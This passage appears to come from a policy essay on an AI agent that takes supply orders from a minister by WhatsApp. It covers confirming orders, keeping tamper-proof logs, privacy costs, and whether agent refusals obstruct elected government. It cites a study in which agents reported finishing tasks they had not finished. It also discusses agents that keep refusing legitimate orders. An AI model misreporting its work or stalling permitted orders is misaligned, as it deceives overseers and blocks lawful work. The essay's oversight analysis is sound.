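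Confirmation works better in these cases than the other three answers, but only if the ministry gives the agent a reliable list of who may order what and a fallback for when the network is down.

### Should the agent keep a copy?

The agent could save the minister's message automatically on arrival, whether or not it carries out the order. Otherwise, a disappearing message may be gone before the American 20-day deadline for forwarding it. In the United States, a message to a federal agency's agent about the agency's supplies would probably already be a federal record. If the agent acted on the order without keeping the message, the agency would lose its own evidence of the order.

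A useful log entry would include the message, the account it came from, the time, the agent's response and the name of anyone who confirmed the order. The log should also include orders the agent refuses, because they may be the first sign that someone has stolen the minister's phone. Separate software should write the log, since agents in the *Agents of Chaos* study sometimes reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Neither the agent nor the minister should be able to delete an entry.

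Automatic copying harms privacy. A minister's private account also contains family and party messages, and an agent in a group chat could record people who never agreed to deal with it. The ministry can reduce the problem by logging only messages addressed to the agent, telling senders that it does so, and letting a records officer remove anything personal. The log would also attract hackers, as TeleMessage's archive did.

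A minister who dislikes the log might phone the depot manager instead. That would leave less evidence than a logged message, and no software rule can prevent it. But the manager can ask what the order is for and write a note afterwards.

### Can the software obstruct an elected leader?

Demanding formality from ministers can be undemocratic. A new government may want to change policy quickly, while some officials would be happy to see procedure stall its instructions. An agent that will not move a lorry without an order number gives those officials another way to delay. A human finance director might sense that the matter is urgent and find a way to help, but a badly designed agent could keep refusing. If every ministry bought the same system, the government would face the same obstacle everywhere, created by unelected engineers and civil servants.

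O'Keefe and colleagues consider a related question unsettled, namely whether Congress could require the executive branch's AI agents to follow the law if this meant refusing a president's interpretation of it. They say the risk of slowing the government's adoption of AI is perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal. They also worry that judges would have too much power, since a single district judge might change how every law-following agent in the country behaved. They suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country.

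These objections are stronger against an agent that refuses orders on legal grounds than against one that asks for confirmation. A minister with the power to move the generators can confirm the order, which delays the move by perhaps five minutes. The agent does not need to judge whether sending them north is wise. When it doubts that an order is lawful, it should generally refer the question to someone accountable for the decision, and refuse by itself only in clear cases. O'Keefe and colleagues would probably want it to refuse more firmly, at least where core constitutional and criminal law is at stake.

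The ministry can also design the system so that obstruction is easy to see. It can send any question left unanswered past a time limit to a named senior official, and it can record how long each order waited and with whom. The minister should be able to change the confirmation rules, within the law, but only through an official channel. If a WhatsApp message could switch them off, anyone holding the minister's phone could do it.

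The ministry's list of powers would still need oversight, because whoever maintains it could delay a minister by leaving out an entry or give a favourite adviser powers that no law supports. The minister, the ministry's lawyers and outside auditors should be able to read the list and see who last changed it.
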